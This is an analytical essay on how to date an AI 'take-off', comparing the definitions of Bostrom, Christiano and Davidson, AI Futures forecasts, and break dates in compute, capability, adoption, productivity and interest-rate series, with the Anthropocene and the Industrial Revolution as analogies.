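The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts' summary, a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that counts take-off as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. World output currently grows by about 3%, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Christiano designed the test to classify a take-off, but an analyst could also use it to date take-off from the start of the first four-year doubling, although nobody could confirm that date until the four years were over.

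A forum post, *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, argues that AI could improve gradually for years and still fail this test. In the simplest model, AI can replace people in any work, so world output is the sum of AI output and human output. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year, AI output grows k-fold a year, and a is the ratio of AI output to human output. The first one-year doubling then begins when

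(1.03 + k·a) / (1 + a) = 2, or a = 0.97 / (k − 2).

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 97% | 119% | slow |
| 4-fold | 49% | 67% | fast |
| 10-fold | 12% | 26% | fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row, but whether take-off counts as fast or slow changes between threefold and fourfold growth. A reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, puts the boundary in the same place. It gives reasons to expect a slower take-off than this model implies, such as that people and AI currently produce more together than they would separately. But it also raises the probability of a fast take-off from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly in scenarios close to the boundary. According to the reply, the classification could even depend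 on how one values AI's work on AI research relative to other mental work.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures take-off by what AI could do rather than by what the economy produces. His take-off starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI. At the 20% mark, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is a fifth of the $50 trillion that goes to labour out of a total of $100 trillion.

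Davidson calls the 20% threshold "fairly arbitrary", but he reasons that a few successes such as self-driving cars could push AI past 5%, and that by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. His simulations give a median take-off of about three years. He also considers measuring take-off as the time world growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. This would be easier to measure but could miss an explosion in capability that had little effect on output at first. Davidson notes that Bostrom's take-off runs from human-level AI to superintelligence, so it begins roughly where Davidson's ends.

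In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time of world output also falls from 21.1 years when full automation is ten years away to 8.4 years when it is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Interpolating between these values gives a rough date for each possible marker.

| Marker | Years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
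| World growth passes 5% a year | 8 |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 3 |
| World growth passes 30% a year | 2.2 |
| The first one-year doubling of world output begins | 1.8 |

The possible starting dates are therefore up to six years apart. On this path, output would grow by about 84% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so Christiano's test would narrowly classify the take-off as fast. Davidson calculated each median separately, so the dates don't come from a single simulated history. His model also leaves out the delay between developing AI and using it, so output responds too early. With a long enough delay, the order would reverse, and AI could be capable of all cognitive work while the world economy still grew by 3% a year.

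The third definition concerns progress inside AI companies, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, it matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, it improves itself without human researchers until it reaches the limits of intelligence. The group also forecasts the time from automated coding to superintelligence, so it uses more than one starting point.

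The definition of a superhuman AI researcher has also changed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from the same group, required an AI that could do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. By November 2026 the group was asking whether a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best humans. Outsiders could not observe any of these milestones directly, and a company might not know it had passed one unless it tried working without its human researchers.

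Forecasts of such milestones are also sensitive to modeling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) finds that changing one parameter of the group's model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The choice of an arbitrary threshold affects the date less when growth is fast. The AI Futures Project extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion would make the date about 20 months earlier. If revenue grew by only 30% a year, the same change would move the date by almost nine years.

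### The Great Acceleration and the plutonium layer

Earth scientists have already tried to find one date for a change in many series. Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues (2015), in *The trajectory of the Anthropocene*, charted 24 global trends from 1750 to 2010 where the data allowed. Twelve cover human activity, such as population, energy use and fertiliser consumption, and twelve cover the environment, such as carbon dioxide and the loss of tropical forest. The first version of these charts, drawn for a 2004 book, showed a sharp increase from about 1950, which became known as the Great Acceleration. The researchers had expected human influence to grow steadily from the Industrial Revolution onwards.

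The mid-century date does not fit every series. Telecommunications took off around 1990 because of mobile phones. The move to cities sped up in the late 1800s and again around 1950, while the spread of farmland slowed from about 1950. Global temperature rose most strongly from about 1970. Steffen and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp mid-century change is clearer in some environmental series than in others.

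The changes look more simultaneous than the evidence warrants. At least six of the 24 series begin between 1948 and 1963, including foreign investment, fish catches and motor vehicles. These series can't show a break around 1950 because they have little or no earlier trend for comparison. Population estimates before 1950 come from a model, and the temperature series is smoothed over 20 years. The researchers identified the acceleration from the charts, without a statistical test for a break. The longer records of energy use and greenhouse gases are much better evidence that something changed in mid-century, but they don't identify a specific year.

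Nuclear weapons provided a more precise date. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and its radioactive traces settled in sediments around the world. Steffen and colleagues proposed this as a unique signal of the start of the Great Acceleration. The Anthropocene Working Group, which prepared the case for a new geological epoch shaped by humans, later chose 1952. Institut Botànic de Barcelona's *The proposal for the ‘Anthropocene’ as a new geological epoch* (2024) describes the group's evidence, which came from the top 10 to 15 centimetres of sediment in Crawford Lake, Canada. Besides radioactive particles, the group listed microplastics, pesticides and fly ash from burning fossil fuels as markers.

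The proposal needed 60% of the votes in an 18-member subcommission. In March 2024, four members voted for it, 12 voted against it and two abstained. The working group challenged the result, complaining of procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS) upheld the vote but said the term would remain an "invaluable descriptor" of human impact (IUGS, 2024).

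The main scientific objection was that people transformed different regions at different times. Philip Gibbard, a voting member of the subcommission, and his colleagues had argued in *The Anthropocene as an Event, not an Epoch* (2022) that no fixed starting date can account for this. They preferred to call the Anthropocene an ongoing event, like other long transformations in Earth's history that began earlier in some places than in others. An event can have a beginning and a peak without a boundary that applies everywhere.

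Plutonium was a good marker because it is easy to detect and arrived almost everywhere on the planet within a few years. Bomb tests did not cause people to use more fertiliser or build more dams, but geologists can still use the plutonium layer to match sediments of the same age. Eos notes that plastics or other manufactured materials could have served instead. The choice of layer could not settle whether the change it was supposed to mark had a single beginning.

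### Different dates for one Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution raises the same problem in economic data. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills fitted trends with breaks to yearly estimates of British output from 1270 to 1913. Output per person had no upward trend until the 1660s. Its growth rate then rose twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Industrial output sped up substantially during the revolution, and Crafts and Mills treat that as its hallmark. An economist using only output per person would have dated the transition too early or too late.

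Single industries give other dates again. By Crafts's earlier estimates, cotton output grew by almost 13% a year in the 1780s, while national output grew by little more than 1%. A simple calculation shows how far apart such dates can be. Suppose a new industry makes up 1% of the economy and suddenly starts growing by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 1%. If s is the industry's share of output, the whole economy grows at

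g = 1% + 9%·s.

At first this adds only 0.09 percentage points to growth. It takes 20 years for the industry's share to reach about 5.6%, the level at which it adds half a point. The industry has a sharp break, but growth in the whole economy speeds up too gradually to have one. The new industry's output counts towards the total immediately, so the gap between the dates doesn't require any delay between cause and effect.

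### What a good marker would need

These cases suggest five criteria for a good marker. It should be sharp enough to date to within a few months, widespread enough to appear in independently collected records, and visible in those records at the same time. The change it marks should last. It should also be tied to the cause of that change, because otherwise it is only a convenient label, like the plutonium layer. A historian can use such a label to divide time into periods, but a forecaster also needs the cause to judge whether the new trend will continue.

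ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is the sharpest candidate for a single marker. It also left a lasting trace in scientific abstracts. To find it, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues counted words in more than 15 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

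In 2024, "delves" appeared in scientific writing more than 25 times as often as expected. The coronavirus pandemic had also changed scientific vocabulary, but mostly by adding nouns for new subjects. The words that became unusually common in 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that could appear in a paper on any subject, so AI writing tools are a much more likely cause than a new research topic.

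The method also gives a minimum for AI use. If 3% of abstracts would be expected to contain at least one word from a chosen list but 13% do, then AI probably influenced at least 10% of all abstracts. The true share is higher because AI can edit an abstract without adding any of the listed words. Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5% for 2024.

This is good evidence that a lasting change in writing followed ChatGPT's release, but it dates the change only to within about a year, because the counts are yearly and papers often appear months after they are written. The trace could also fade if authors learn to delete the best-known words, even if they use AI more. Most importantly, it records adoption by only one profession. Neither training compute nor the best models' test scores changed pace in November 2022, so ChatGPT's release is a good marker for public use but not for progress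 in AI.

### Reasoning models and the coincidences of late 2025

The release of the first reasoning models in September 2024 is more closely tied to capability. It coincided with the jump in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and came a month before the estimated break in time horizons, though older kinds of model had already begun to improve faster in spring 2024.

One adoption series changed at about the same time, with ChatGPT's weekly users growing fastest between August 2024 and March 2025. Reasoning models probably weren't the cause, because OpenAI at first offered them only to paying customers, who made up a small share of its users. Surveys of firms show no break in that period. If reasoning models did change the pace of AI progress, the effect on most other series was too small or too slow to produce a break at the same date.

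Late 2025 looks like a better candidate at first, because capability, adoption and productivity all seem to rise within a few months. US productivity grew very strongly in the third quarter, Anthropic's models began to improve faster in about October, and reported AI use in the Census survey jumped in November.

Only the first of these changes is a plausible sign of take-off. The Census Bureau had changed its question, and a single strong quarter of productivity growth is mostly noise. Even within Anthropic, capability and revenue did not clearly change in the same lasting way, since revenue growth surged in early 2026 and then fell back to roughly its earlier pace. An analyst should therefore check each series separately before treating a coincidence as confirmation.

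### Would interest rates give an earlier signal?

Financial markets could in principle react to take-off before it appears in other data. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. Both beliefs should push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A simple version of the theory is

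r = ρ + γ·g + x,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how strongly people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time, and x is the yearly risk of extinction.

The same signal would therefore appear whether investors expected a good or a bad outcome. Chow and colleagues also find that higher expected growth has coincided with higher long-term real rates across countries. Because rates were low when they wrote, they conclude that investors did not expect either kind of transformation soon.

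The theory predicts a large rise in long-term real rates only if investors are fairly confident that growth will speed up. Suppose they start to expect growth of 10% instead of 2% during the last ten of the next thirty years. With γ at 1, the average real rate over the thirty years should rise by 8 × 10/30, or 2.7 percentage points. If they think this outcome is only 10% likely, the rise is about 0.27 points. Ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can easily move long-term rates that much.

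In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas we would expect them to rise if each release had made investors more confident that take-off was near. In the researchers' model, the fall means that investors expected slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely, including both extinction and a world without scarcity.

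A new model could lower yields because it was less impressive than investors had feared or hoped. The sample of releases is also small, and other news moves bond prices in the same weeks. The result is weak evidence about what investors believe about AI, but it shows that the direction of the signal is not obvious. A rise in rates would also be hard to interpret, because AI companies now borrow heavily to build data centres, which can push up rates even if lenders don't expect a take-off.

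Interest rates have a more basic problem as a synchronous marker, because they should move when investors change their minds, which could happen twenty years before growth rises or not at all. Even if rates correctly predicted take-off, their break date would come before those of the series they predicted.

### The dates side by side

The table collects the main estimates. Some are fitted break dates, while others are dates that analysts chose before they measured the change.

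| Series | Date | Kind of change | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2010–12 | slope change | fitted lines cross in about 2008–09 |
| Largest training runs | late 2015 | level jump | may not form a separate group |
| ChatGPT users | November 2022 | new series | no earlier trend |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | 2023 | slope change | starting date assumed; old trend passed only in about 2025 |
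| Jobs of young workers exposed to AI | start of 2023 | slope change | spring 2021 to spring 2023 from rounding alone |
| US labour productivity | start of 2023 | slope change or noise | up to 17 years either way |
| Words in scientific abstracts | 2023–24 | rapid rise | about a year |
| ECI | April 2024 | slope change | March 2023 to August 2024; September 2024 with separate lines for reasoning models |
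| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | slope change | estimated from older scores |
| Anthropic's internal index | October 2025 | slope change or jump | new slope 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one |
| Anthropic's revenue | first half of 2026 | level jump | one quarter of data on either side |
| Business adoption in surveys | none found | | change of question in November 2025 |
| Long-term interest rates | none established | | many other causes |

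No single date fits all of these series. The latest plausible date for the change in training compute is about 2012, and the earliest for the ECI is March 2023. Spring 2023 is roughly compatible with capital spending, productivity, young workers' jobs and the early end of the ECI's interval, but it is too late for training compute and too early for time horizons and the changes at Anthropic. The overlap is weak evidence of a common cause because the intervals are so wide. The one for productivity spans 34 years.

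In theory, it is more plausible that the changes came in sequence, first in computing power, then in capability, adoption, output and jobs. Five series that broke at random times would have a 1 in 120 chance of following this order, so finding it would be impressive. But the estimated dates don't follow it. The ECI's break in 2024 comes after the launch of ChatGPT and the apparent changes in productivity and young workers' jobs, all of which it should precede.

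This doesn't rule out a causal chain, because adoption may depend on the level of capability rather than how fast it is rising. OpenAI's model of late 2022 was good enough for many everyday tasks, and the chat window made it easy to use. Its success could then have changed investment and perhaps hiring, even if the slope of the ECI had not changed earlier. But an analyst who chooses the delays and thresholds after seeing the dates can fit a story like this to almost any order of events. A fair test would fix the expected delays first and then apply them to countries or industries that adopted AI at different times.

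Some of the changes may have little to do with one another. Graphics chips explain much of the change in compute around 2010, while the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the change in young workers' jobs. Others are clearly linked, since revenue and investment from one wave of AI pay for training the next. On present evidence, the dates seem to mark several partly linked changes. The event that Gibbard and his colleagues proposed is a better model for these changes than a geological boundary.

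### The case for and against a composite index

A composite index would combine the series into one number and look for a break in that. For each series i, the analyst subtracts the old average growth rate μᵢ from the latest growth rate xᵢ, divides by the normal variation σᵢ, and takes a weighted average:

index = Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ.

Averaging several series into an index reduces noise. With five equally weighted series whose errors are independent, the error in the index is less than half as large as in a single series. If all five speed up together, the index can reveal a change that is too small to detect in any one of them. Using an index also makes it harder to pick whichever series supports a favourite date, provided the analyst fixes the weights in advance. The case for an index is strongest in an extreme take-off. If world output doubled within a year, almost every economic series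 would have to move, and lags of a few months would hardly affect the estimated date.

When changes are gradual and uneven, as they have been so far, an index could produce a date on which nothing happened. Suppose an index averages two series over twelve years. One speeds up in year four and the other speeds up by the same amount in year eight. A kinked line fitted to the level of the index puts the break in year six, when neither series sped up. In a search for a single shift in the index's growth rate, years four and eight fit equally well, so the result depends on noise. Giving one series more weight moves the date towards that series' break.

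The weights would be a matter of judgement, because nobody knows how many points of capability should count as much as one point of productivity growth. Including both the ECI and time horizons would count much of the same evidence twice. The most recent values would also depend mainly on series that update quickly, such as test scores and revenue, since productivity figures arrive later and are revised for years. An apparent take-off in the latest quarter might then disappear when the slower data came in.

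An analyst could instead publish the share of series that have sped up, along with the first and last break dates. This would show whether a change was spreading without assigning it a single date. The analyst should count each group of similar series as one and allow for false alarms.
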